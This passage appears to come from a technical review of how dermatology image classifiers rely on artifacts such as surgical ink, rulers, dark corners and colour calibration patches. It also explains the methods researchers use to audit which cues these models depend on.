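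The AUC barely reflects the harm done by ink. The study has 2,461 possible pairs of a melanoma and a mole, and the AUC of 0.969 without ink means that the network ranked about 76 of them wrongly. With ink, it ranked about 192 wrongly, which is still under 8 percent. Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so their order mostly stayed the same, but many moles moved past the cut-off. Maron and colleagues saw the same pattern with the black corners of the Portuguese pictures.

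Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas than on moles in the training images, so the network learned to associate ink with melanoma. This is likely, because doctors tend to mark suspicious lesions. However, a network that had never seen ink might also mistake a dark violet line for pigment, and comparing inked and clean pictures does not show which explanation is right. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can correct a bad association by balancing the training images but would have to add inked images if the network had never seen ink.

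### Rulers and black frames

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) later tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas, so they did not have to photograph each lesion twice. This gave them seven sets of pictures that differed only in the scale bar. Testing several designs is sensible because one manufacturer's thick black bar could easily affect a network's output even if another's thin bar did not.

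Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, used digital insertion on three networks they trained on ISIC images. Two were convolutional networks, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2. The third was a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into small squares and relates them to one another without convolution. They pasted five kinds of black frame, round and rectangular, into every test picture, and did the same with rulers copied from other photographs.

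| Network | Predictions changed by a frame | Share of these changes from benign to malignant | Predictions changed by a ruler | Share of these changes from malignant to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 99% | 1.9% | 79% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 95% | 2.3% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 66.6% | 100% | 2.5% | 93% |

Adding a frame around the picture changed the transformer's answer for two-thirds of the images, always from benign to malignant. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are really malignant, fell from 0.89 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Testing on ordinary pictures had not revealed this weakness, and the transformer had scored slightly higher on them than the other two models.

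Rulers changed only 2.3 percent of EfficientNet's predictions, but its F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Nearly all of the changes were from malignant to benign. Malignant images were presumably a minority in the test, so a small number of these changes could lower F1 sharply.

The frames had the effect that the training data would predict. In 4,001 images labelled by hand, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found frames in 26 percent of the malignant images and 5 percent of the benign ones. The effect of the rulers is harder to explain. Rulers appeared in 29 percent of the malignant images and 21 percent of the benign ones, so a network trained on similar data should have treated a ruler as a weak sign of cancer, but all three networks treated it as a sign of a benign lesion. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues cite earlier work in which rulers were associated with benign lesions. The labelled images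 also came from two ISIC collections, so the mixture used for training may have had a different balance. Counting rulers would have given the wrong prediction here, and only the insertion test showed how they affected the networks' classifications.

Other networks can have the opposite bias. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random parts of their test images, they found a few cases in which erasing ruler marks made the network rate a lesion as less likely to be malignant.

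### Dark corners

Most black frames in real pictures come from the dermatoscope. Its lens is round and the photograph is rectangular, so the corners stay dark unless the photographer zooms in or somebody crops the picture. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market‐approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) examined how dark corners affect a commercial classifier. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) then assembled 10,250 public images to study their effect on networks they trained.

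Dark corners depend partly on the lesion's size. Pewton and colleagues point out that if a doctor zooms in far enough to remove the corners, a large lesion may no longer fit in the picture. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so their images should have dark corners more often, and in the collection Pewton and colleagues started from, they did. It had equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, but 2,062 of the melanoma images had dark corners, and the team had to add 1,493 images of other lesions with dark corners to match that number. Only about 569 of the original images of other lesions must therefore have had dark corners, so almost four in five pictures with dark corners showed a melanoma.

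For their main test, they trained a network on 6,126 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, half of which showed melanomas. They then filled in the corners of the test images with two standard inpainting algorithms and ran the same network again. The table gives the results for one of these algorithms, Telea.

| Size of the dark corners | Sensitivity, corners visible | Specificity, corners visible | Sensitivity, corners filled in | Specificity, corners filled in |
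|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86% | 32% | 86% | 30% |
| Medium | 91% | 24% | 88% | 30% |
| Large | 99% | 1% | 72% | 50% |

When the dark corners were large, the network classified nearly every lesion as melanoma. Filling them in brought half of the benign lesions back below the cut-off, but some melanomas also fell below it, and sensitivity dropped by 27 points. The AUC still rose from 0.58 to 0.68, so the network was better at ranking melanomas above benign lesions.

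This network's training pictures had no dark corners, so it cannot have learned to associate them with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues had expected it to classify most of these pictures as melanoma, noting that many melanomas are dark brown or black. A network trained only on clean pictures may respond to a large black area as if it were pigment. An artifact can therefore cause false alarms without being a shortcut in the strict sense, which is also why the ink result does not establish what the commercial network had learned.

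Small dark corners did almost no harm. Specificity was very low, about 30 percent, with or without them. Over the whole test set, the AUC was 0.61 with the corners visible and 0.65 with them filled in, compared with 0.88 on the clean images that Pewton and colleagues had held back from training. Most of the drop must have come from other differences between the clean images and those with dark corners, such as the equipment, the magnification or the kinds of lesion. If they had only compared clean images with images that had dark corners, they would have attributed the whole drop to the corners.

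They also trained a network on pictures of melanomas and other lesions, with realistic dark corners pasted onto both kinds. This network no longer classified lesions as melanoma because of the corners, and its specificity on images with large corners was 80 percent. But its sensitivity on those images was only 39 percent, so it now missed most of the melanomas.

### Colour patches

Coloured calibration patches, which are stickers that help to standardise colour, are a much purer case of a shortcut. In the 21,804 ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, the patches appeared only next to benign lesions. In *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) found in early experiments on ISIC images that the networks were using the patches as cues, so they cropped the images by hand before continuing.

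Nauta and colleagues measured the effect of colour patches by removing them from benign pictures and inserting them into malignant ones. To remove a patch, they located it by its colour, widened the outline slightly so that no coloured rim remained, and filled the hole with an inpainting network. The network had first been trained to repair photographs of celebrities' faces, and they retrained it on skin images without patches. To insert a patch, they cut one out of a benign picture and pasted it beside a malignant lesion. They discarded the pictures in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

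The classifier labelled a lesion malignant if it put the probability of malignancy at 0.4 or higher. Removing the colour patches raised that probability for 99.7 percent of the benign pictures, by 0.27 on average, and specificity on these pictures fell from 99.9 to 78.8 percent. Inserting patches changed the probability by 0.46 on average, nearly always downward. Sensitivity fell from 88.6 to 19.1 percent, which means the classifier detected about 69 of the 361 malignant lesions instead of about 320.

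Two controls support this result. Inpainting random areas of pictures without patches lowered sensitivity only from 90.2 to 87.0 percent, so inpainting has little effect by itself. The pasted patches might also have hidden something important, so Nauta and colleagues inpainted exactly the area each patch had covered. The scores stayed close to the originals, which means the patches themselves caused the drop.

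They then inpainted every colour patch in the training images and retrained the classifier. It did about as well as before on the full test set, with sensitivity falling from 90.2 to 86.8 percent and specificity rising from 75.0 to 77.5 percent. These overall figures don't reveal which of the two classifiers misses four in five malignant lesions when a colour patch lies next to them.

Patches affected the retrained classifier less, but its sensitivity still fell from 83.9 to 51.2 percent when Nauta and colleagues pasted them next to malignant lesions. The researchers suspect that its answers became unreliable because patches were now unfamiliar. Some coloured rims may also have survived the inpainting and taught the classifier the old association. If unfamiliarity is the reason, unfamiliar objects can push the score in either direction, since unfamiliar dark corners made lesions look malignant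 in the study by Pewton and colleagues.

The original classifier's 75 percent specificity is an average of 99.9 percent on benign pictures with patches and 53.7 percent on those without. The patches alone don't seem to explain this gap, because the retrained classifier had it too. It correctly classified 99.3 percent of the benign lesions whose patches had been inpainted and 58.6 percent of those that never had one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tended to appear beside lesions that were more obviously benign. The pictures with patches may also share some other feature, such as the look of a particular camera, that identifies them as benign even after the patch is gone. Or the classifier may have learned to recognise the inpainting, which occurred only in benign training images. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of that, although random inpainting lowered the retrained classifier's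 sensitivity by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the original.

### False alarms and hidden melanomas

A cue that a network associates with melanoma, such as a black frame, causes false alarms when it appears around a mole. Cues associated with benign lesions, such as colour patches, can make the network miss a melanoma, which is the more dangerous error. A false alarm causes some worry and usually leads to a biopsy, which leaves a scar but lets the pathologist identify the mole. If the network classifies a melanoma as benign, there may be no biopsy, and nobody learns of the mistake until the tumour has grown.

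The absence of a cue has the opposite effect. In a clinic that never uses colour patches, a classifier like the one Nauta and colleagues trained would not miss melanomas because of patches, but it would rate every picture as slightly suspicious because the patch was missing. Similarly, a network that relies on ink may give too low a score to a melanoma that no surgeon has marked yet, which is the kind a screening tool is supposed to find. The commercial network missed only one of 23 unmarked melanomas, which shows no sign of this problem, but a moderate loss of sensitivity could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample. How many false alarms or missed cancers a given shift in scores causes per thousand patients depends on how common melanoma is among them.

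### How much a patch gives away

The patches are simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of malignant and benign pictures, with patches in half of the benign ones and none of the malignant ones. A program that ignores the lesion gives every picture with a patch a score of 0 and every other picture a score of 1. Pick one malignant and one benign picture at random. Half of the time, the benign picture has a patch and the program ranks the pair correctly. The other half of the time, neither has a patch and the scores are tied, which counts as half a success:

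AUC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The missing patch is informative too. Without looking, the probability that a picture is malignant is 50 percent. Among the pictures without a patch, it is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

so the absence of a sticker raises the probability from 50 to 67 percent. With the actual share of benign pictures that had patches, 46 percent, the AUC is 0.73 and the probability is 65 percent. The AUC doesn't depend on the balance of the classes, but the probability does. In the images that Nauta and colleagues used, only 11 percent were malignant, and among those without a patch it was about 20 percent.

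An AUC of 0.73 is slightly higher than the 0.711 that Bissoto and colleagues got from the background around their large boxes. But the two numbers come from different selections of ISIC images, so patches alone do not account for the earlier result.

### Seven artifacts, counted by hand

To find out what accounts for it, Bissoto and colleagues went back through their ISIC and Atlas images in 2020 and noted by hand which ones contained dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink or patches. They expected these artifacts to explain it, but each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis.

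A cue can be useful despite a modest correlation, however, when one diagnosis is much rarer than the other. Bissoto and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For the images of Nauta and colleagues, the coefficient between having a patch and being benign is only 0.30, even though patches alone give an AUC of 0.73. If the classes were equal in size and half of the benign images had patches, the coefficient would be 0.58. The low correlations therefore do not completely rule out the artifacts as useful cues.

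Several weak cues can also add up, a possibility Bissoto and colleagues raise. The formula for combining independent cues gives a total AUC of about 0.70 for seven cues with an AUC of 0.58 each, which is barely better than guessing. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes bell-shaped scores, while an artifact is either present or absent. Real artifacts also overlap, as when one clinic uses both gel and rulers, and overlapping cues add less.

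A network could combine these cues only if it could detect them. Bissoto and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise each artifact, using either whole ISIC images or ISIC images with 90 percent covered by a black box, and tested them on other ISIC images and on the Atlas. The AUCs in this table measure how well the networks detected each artifact, not melanoma. The Atlas has no gel borders or patches.

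| Artifact | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas, whole image | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Gel border | 0.934 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| Ruler | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
| Colour patch | 0.982 | 0.979 | – | – |

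The networks still recognised every artifact well above chance on ISIC images when only a tenth of the picture was left, and they recognised colour patches almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that melanoma classifiers use the artifacts, but Bissoto and colleagues also made classifiers rely on them by exaggerating their correlation with the diagnosis in the training set.

The ink row shows the strangest result. With 90 percent of the picture covered, a network identified which ISIC images contained ink with an AUC of 0.814, but it did no better than chance on the Atlas. One possible explanation is that ink looks different in the Atlas or lies closer to the lesion, under the box. Another is that the network may have identified the ISIC contributor from the colour or sharpness of the rim, rather than detecting ink in the boxed pictures. That would help on ISIC if some contributors used ink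 more than others, but it would not help on the Atlas.

### Traces of the camera

Bissoto and colleagues thought this kind of trace was the most likely explanation for what their networks had found in the background. Small differences in equipment or procedure may be invisible to people but easy for a network to exploit. Nobody can annotate these differences by hand, but researchers can imitate some of them by changing a picture's colour or sharpness.

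Petrie and colleagues did this with two networks, Wide ResNet and Inception-v3, changing one property at a time by a controlled amount. They gave each network two tasks. One was to tell melanoma from everything else. The other was to decide between "biopsy" and "follow", where "biopsy" covered all cancers and certain precancerous or atypical growths, as well as any harmless lesion that a doctor had removed and sent to a pathologist. These are the AUCs of Wide ResNet:

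| Test pictures | Melanoma or other | Biopsy or follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Strongest blur | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Strongest shift toward blue | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Strongest increase in saturation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Blur reduced performance most on the melanoma task, presumably because it removes fine structures that dermatologists also use. On the biopsy task, a shift toward blue reduced performance more than blur did. Petrie and colleagues altered every picture in the same way regardless of diagnosis, so the table shows how fragile the networks were but not directly whether they used colour as a shortcut.

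The AUC of 0.99 is still suspiciously high. The network had to predict, among other things, which harmless moles a doctor had decided to remove, and doctors disagree about that too often for anyone to predict it almost perfectly from the lesion. But in the ISIC Archive, the decision is tied to the source of the picture, since pathologists had confirmed all the Queensland diagnoses in HAM10000 but hardly any of those from the MoleMax system. A network that recognised the camera by its colours could do well on the biopsy task, and a colour shift would make it much less accurate. Petrie and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and suspicious moles may also differ in colour from ordinary ones. To separate the two explanations, someone could repeat the biopsy task with removed and unremoved moles from a single clinic and a single camera. If the AUC stayed near 0.99, the network's predictions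 would have to come from the skin.

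## Finding out which cues a trained model uses

Inserting a ruler or a colour patch into an image tests only artifacts that researchers already suspect. If the classifier relies on skin texture or the tint of the light, they may never think to test for it. Researchers can also start with a trained classifier and search for whatever changes its score. Dermatology studies have done this with heat maps, statistical tests, generated images and ranked lists of concepts.

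### Heat maps

A heat map colours a photograph according to how much each part contributed to the score. The best-known method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid has high values where the layer detected one particular pattern. Grad-CAM first computes how much the melanoma score would change if the values in a feature map rose slightly. The average over all cells of feature map k is its weight, wₖ. The heat in the cell at row i and column j is then

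heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

where Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in that cell. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with the values 2 and 1 gets a heat of 0.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, which the formula turns into zero. Anything that lowers the melanoma score therefore vanishes from the map. A colour patch that makes a network call a lesion benign would show up only if somebody also drew the map for the benign score.

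The map can show no finer detail than the network's last layer. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) used a variant called Grad-CAM++, which weights individual cells differently, on EfficientNet V2 with images of 384 by 384 pixels. The network shrinks an image by a factor of 32 by the last layer, so the map has only 12 by 12 cells, which the software stretches smoothly over the photograph. If a lesion 10 mm wide takes up half the width of the picture, each cell covers about 1.7 mm of skin. Two people tracing the lesion's border typically disagree over a strip less than half that wide. Each cell also responds to an area larger than its own square, so the heat may not lie exactly over the feature that caused it.

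Ilyosbekov reports mean attention of 0.60 for the lesion and 0.53 for its border, and concludes that the network looks mostly at the lesion. The border score is the average heat inside a widened band along the lesion's edge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lesion score is apparently a similar average. A lesion average of 0.60 supports the conclusion only if the background's average is lower, and the paper doesn't give that figure. The border score also combines attention to skin and tumour, because the band covers both sides of the edge.

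Even a perfectly sharp map would show only a location. Heat along the border could come from an irregular outline, an abrupt end to the pigment, redness in the adjoining skin, or the lesion's size, which the edge's position shows. For one melanoma, Ilyosbekov also tested the network's response to several concepts. Large diameter strongly supported the diagnosis, while an irregular border counted slightly against it. The diameter was measured in pixels, so the network may have been responding to how much of the frame the lesion filled, as in the box experiments of Bolelli and colleagues.

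In 2021, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues raised further objections to heat maps in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. A heat map explains one decision about one image, and other researchers had found such maps fragile and insufficiently sensitive to the network's own parameters. Some cues also have no specific location, since asymmetry is a property of the whole lesion and a patient's age can affect the whole picture. Of the twelve features that Reimers and colleagues wanted to test, only the colour patches occupied a definite region. Heat maps do work for the patches, and the paper cites earlier work by Rieger and colleagues in which the maps highlighted them.

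### Testing named features

Reimers and colleagues measured each feature separately and tested whether a classifier's scores depended on it. A simple correlation would be misleading. Melanomas tend to be more asymmetrical than moles, so the scores of any good classifier will correlate with asymmetry, even if the classifier uses only colour. The remedy is to compare melanomas with other melanomas and benign lesions with other benign lesions. If X is the feature and s the score, the test uses

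X′ = X − average X for that diagnosis

s′ = s − average s for that diagnosis

If melanomas with an unusually high X also tend to score higher than other melanomas, the classifier probably uses X or something that accompanies it.

They ran three tests for each feature and counted it as used if at least two were positive. The first, partial correlation, tests for a straight-line relation between X′ and s′. To see whether the relation could be due to chance, they shuffled the values a thousand times and required the real result to beat 99 percent of the shuffled ones. The second test checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other. The third, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, can detect curved relations and changes in spread as well as straight lines, but its result depends on a setting the researcher must choose.

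The classifiers followed two successful designs from the ISIC challenges. The first supplied nine models that detected melanoma and six that detected seborrheic keratosis. The second was a reduced version of the 2019 winner, in which five small networks together gave a separate score for each of eight diagnoses. The resulting 23 sets of results are less independent than they look, because the nine melanoma models use only three network architectures, with different ways of combining predictions on altered copies of an image.

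As a control, Reimers and colleagues tested four features that should not matter: the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the ISIC Archive, and the digit that a handwritten-digit classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. Only 3 of the 92 results in their tables were positive, and none concerned orientation. Two concerned the image number, for the combined model's melanoma and mole scores. These two may be real effects, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so a network that recognised a clinic or camera could produce scores that vary with the number.

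The table shows how many models used each of the other features, counted from the individual test results.

| Feature | Melanoma models (of 9) | Keratosis models (of 6) | Scores of the combined model (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
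| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colour patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The melanoma models thus responded to two of the four ABCD features, and to age and colour patches. The patch result agrees with the experiments of Nauta and colleagues. Reimers and colleagues explain that most of the patches come from SONIC, a study of moles in children, which is why they appear only beside benign lesions.

Several of the other results depend on how Reimers and colleagues measured the feature. The ABCD rule scores the border by how abruptly the pigment stops, but their version was

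border = 4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle and smaller for a ragged shape. The models therefore responded to the shape of the outline, which does not show that they responded to an abrupt edge. For the number of colours, a single pixel of a given colour was enough to count it. A stray pixel could change the result, so the weak findings for colour may reflect a poor measurement.

The study measured "skin colour" as the main variation in the colour of a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the photograph. The square's colour also depends on the lighting, the camera's colour balance and any shadow at the edge of the lens. In slides for the study, Reimers and colleagues attribute the skin-colour result to a bias in the ISIC 2017 images. A model could learn such a bias from the patients' skin or from the equipment, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

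The third test detected a dependence on dermoscopic structures in 20 of the 23 cases, but partial correlation detected it in only four. Reimers and colleagues suggest that a lesion with many kinds of structure is harder to classify, so its score becomes less certain without moving consistently toward either diagnosis.

A positive result can also come from a very small effect. With the 10,015 images of HAM10000, which the study used for most of the features, a correlation of about 0.026 is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. A feature with that correlation would explain less than 0.1 percent of the variation in scores among images with the same diagnosis. The finding that all nine melanoma models depended on age therefore does not show that age had much influence on any of them.

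The test also doesn't prove that the networks detected age from the skin. Older patients have more keratoses, and a melanoma model may give keratoses higher scores than moles. If the comparison grouped both as "not melanoma", the scores would depend on age even if the network used only the lesion. Reimers and colleagues argue that any dependence remaining after they account for the diagnosis must come from the classifier, but they acknowledge that real features overlap. Separating the effects of these features requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

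### Generating a picture that changes the answer

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to alter a photograph of a lesion until a classifier's output changed. They did not choose beforehand which feature to alter. Dermatologists then described how the altered picture, called a counterfactual, differed from the original.

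In the preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, the generating network receives a photograph and a target score, such as 0.05 or 0.95. It is trained to produce an altered picture that the classifier scores close to the target and that another network cannot easily distinguish from a real photograph. It must also be able to turn the altered picture back into something close to the original. This last requirement discourages unnecessary changes, but DeGrave and colleagues relaxed it considerably because the changes were otherwise too small for people to see.

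They generated a benign and a malignant version of each photograph and compared the two. Comparing either version with the original would have been riskier, because the generator might add the same flaw to every image it produces.

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers:

| Classifier | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs |
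| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model with a later version approved in Europe | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images |

Each classifier needed two generators, one for dermoscopic images and one for ordinary photographs, and each took between a week and a month to train. After discarding pictures with visible flaws, DeGrave and colleagues kept 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs. Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, and DeGrave and colleagues grouped these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could choose from.

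The most frequent difference, for every classifier, was darker pigment in the lesion. It went with a malignant answer, as it would for a dermatologist, except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, which it had never seen in training. More colours also typically made the classifiers' answers more malignant, which suggests that the weak colour result of Reimers and colleagues does not hold for classifiers in general. Some classifiers responded to atypical pigment networks or a blue-white veil.

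The background mattered too, but often in different directions:

| Change in the background | Effect on the answer | What it might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker tint | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Lighting or colour balance |
| Brown spots | Varied between classifiers | Age or sun exposure |
| More hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | Body site |
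| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Body site, age or sun exposure |
| Redness or visible vessels | Varied between classifiers and types of image | Inflammation or a reaction around the lesion |
| Darker skin | Malignant in photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Skin tone, shadow or exposure |

Redness around a lesion did not shift all the classifiers' answers in the same direction, as it should have if it were a robust sign that each had discovered independently. Dermatologists have associated a pink rim with melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that irritated keratoses can have one too. Redness may still be a real sign that some of the classifiers learned badly, but their disagreement makes a shared discovery unlikely.

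The darker skin is especially hard to interpret. Sometimes it covered the whole background, and sometimes it lay in a shadow or right beside the lesion, where it effectively made the lesion larger. "Darker background" could therefore describe a response to skin tone, lighting or lesion size.

DeGrave and colleagues tested one of their findings directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images by a controlled amount and running the original classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's scores towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had predicted. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. This confirms that tint alone can affect a classifier's score. The team had no similarly controlled way to add skin grooves or remove brown spots, so the evidence for those cues rests on the generated images.

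How often the dermatologists noticed a change is also a poor guide to its importance. A generator may mostly make changes that are easy to draw, and a change too subtle to notice can greatly alter the score. Rare artifacts, such as the patches DeGrave and colleagues mention, may not appear at all. Dermatologists are most likely to miss a cue they have no name for, though it would be the most interesting one if it came from the tumour.

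### Ranking thousands of concepts

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the dermatologists' descriptions with a list of words in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. These models take text and images as input and answer in text. A user can show one a photograph of a lesion and ask whether it is benign or malignant, without training it for that task. Janizek and colleagues studied two small open models, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and OpenFlamingo-4B, using ordinary clinical photographs from a collection with a wide range of skin tones.

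Their method starts with the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatological terms. A separate program that matches images with text rates how well each word fits each photograph. Janizek and colleagues then look inside the multimodal model and find, for each word, the direction in which its internal values tend to move when the word fits better. Finally, they calculate how much a small step in that direction would raise or lower the probability of the answer "malignant":

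importance of concept k = average over images of (gradient of the log-probability of "malignant" · vₖ)

where vₖ is the direction for concept k. Ranking 20,000 concepts on 328 photographs takes about a minute and a half, compared with at least a week for one of DeGrave's generators.

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on drawings of simple shapes. They trained models to rely on known features, such as colour or stripes, and compared the method's importance scores with the effect of changing the features. Across eight pairs of features, the correlation was 0.53. The method worked well for six pairs but failed for the two that concerned position (left versus right and top versus bottom).

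In a harder test, a feature was associated with the negative answer in the training images but with the positive answer in the test images. The ranking got the direction of the feature's effect right in 92 percent of 60 trials. A method that only correlated the feature with the model's answers was right in 18 percent, because it picked up the new association in the test images. Reimers and colleagues compare images with the same label, which this simpler method did not do, so the result does not count against their tests.

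On the clinical photographs, two of the concepts that made "malignant" more likely for the 3B model were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds in the skin). The photographs that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple surgical ink, not tattoos or bleeds. A researcher who read only the list of concepts would have missed the ink.

The ink's influence seemed to depend on the prompt. Earlier work had found that giving GPT-4o a few solved examples improved its answers for patients with dark skin and worsened them for patients with light skin. The 3B model showed the same pattern. The ink-related concepts were significant for both groups when the prompt had no solved examples, but only for patients with dark skin when it included some.

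Janizek and colleagues tested this prediction on pictures of bare skin they had generated with Gemini 3. They drew four purple dots with a 30-pixel radius at random places on each picture and made ten slightly altered copies of each. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the dots made the answer "malignant" more likely on both light and dark skin. When it contained 4 malignant and 12 benign examples, the dots did so only on dark skin, as predicted.

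The dots clearly affected the model, but the experiment is less conclusive about whether the model uses ink as a shortcut. The pictures contained no lesion, so the model may have treated the dark dots as lesions. Janizek and colleagues also recorded only the probability of "malignant". The probability of "benign" may have risen too, so the model's choice between the two might not have changed. Winkler and colleagues avoided both problems by using real lesions and counting errors. A similar experiment with the multimodal models, with dots of other colours as a control, would show whether these models use ink as a shortcut.

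The larger model also responded to the part of the body shown. Concepts such as "neck" and "hair" made "malignant" less likely, and "hair" corresponded mainly to pictures of scalps. When Janizek and colleagues placed generated skin on a face or scalp, the probability of "malignant" was lower than on plain skin. These pictures had no lesions either, so they show that the model responds to body site, but not how many melanomas it would miss on the face or scalp.

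The method requires access to a model's internal values, which companies do not normally provide for commercial models. OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, and newer models may respond to ink differently.

### Location, dependence and effect

Suppose a classifier responded to faint redness in the first millimetre of skin around melanomas. Grad-CAM might highlight an area near the edge of the lesion, which would show roughly where the cue was but not that it was redness. The tests of Reimers and colleagues could show that scores depended on the redness, but only if somebody had thought to measure it in that narrow ring. The tests would also be positive if the classifier used something else that usually occurs with redness, such as an ulcer in the lesion.

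A generated counterfactual could redden the ring and raise the score even if nobody had suspected redness beforehand. That would be evidence that redness has a causal effect on the classifier, provided the generator had not also darkened or enlarged the lesion. Concept ranking might put "pink" or "rash" near the top of its list. Because the method uses gradients, that result would point to an effect inside the model, but it would be unlikely to show where the redness was. With either method, researchers would still have to redden the same ring in real photographs, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the scores again. If the scores rose, the redness would be a cause of the classifier's answer, whether it came from the tumour or from the clinic shaving the skin before taking the picture.

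## What healthy-looking skin can tell about the lesion beside it

Redness around a mole may come from decades of sun exposure rather than from a tumour or shaving. Sun damage is one of several context cues, which are facts about the patient rather than the tumour that a dermoscopic photograph can show. Brown spots and widened vessels suggest long sun exposure and often an older patient. Hair and the pattern of skin grooves vary by body part, and skin colour gives some idea of how easily the skin burns. Doctors also look at the patient's other moles, which rarely fit in the same photograph.

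*A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for some of these cues. The dataset has 33,126 dermoscopic images of 2,056 patients from clinics on three continents, and 584 of the images show melanomas. The patients with a melanoma were 57.7 years old on average, and the others were 49.6. In the dataset, 24 percent of the men had at least one melanoma, compared with 17 percent of the women.

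### What a context cue does to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the number of melanomas for each benign lesion:

odds after = odds before × P(cue | melanoma) / P(cue | benign)

Body site can serve as the cue. The collection has 584 melanomas and 32,542 benign lesions, so before the site is considered, the odds of melanoma are 0.018, a probability of 1.8 percent. The head and neck account for 74 of the melanomas (12.7 percent) and 1,781 of the benign lesions (5.5 percent). The ratio of these percentages is 2.3, which raises the odds for a lesion there to 0.042 and the probability to 4.0 percent. For a lesion on the leg, the ratio is 0.83 and the probability falls to 1.5 percent.

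A doctor would be right to take this into account. Suppose a lesion's appearance triples the odds of melanoma, and the doctor removes everything with a probability above 5 percent. On the face, the lesion reaches 11 percent and the doctor removes it. On the leg, it reaches 4.3 percent and stays. (This assumes that the same appearance is equally informative on both sites, which is a simplification.)

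But if two lesions lie on the same cheek, both get the factor of 2.3. When the doctor compares them, it cancels:

odds of lesion 1 / odds of lesion 2 = effect of appearance 1 / effect of appearance 2

The body site makes both lesions more suspicious but doesn't help a doctor decide which one to remove. The same is true of the patient's age and sex, and of sun damage across the whole cheek.

The AUC does not show this difference because it compares lesions from different patients. In this collection, scoring each lesion by the melanoma rate of its body site gives an AUC of about 0.57. A much better cue of the same kind would be something in the skin that showed exactly which patients had a melanoma. If a program used that cue to give every lesion on those patients a score of 1 and every other lesion a score of 0, all 584 melanomas would score 1, but so would 6,343 of the benign lesions. The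 AUC would be 0.90, although the program could not distinguish any patient's melanoma from the roughly fifteen benign lesions photographed on the same person.

No real cue identifies patients that well. Still, the 0.711 that Bissoto and colleagues got from the background is far below 0.90, so a network could in principle reach 0.711 without detecting anything specific to the skin next to the tumour. Comparing only lesions from the same patient would remove most of this effect.

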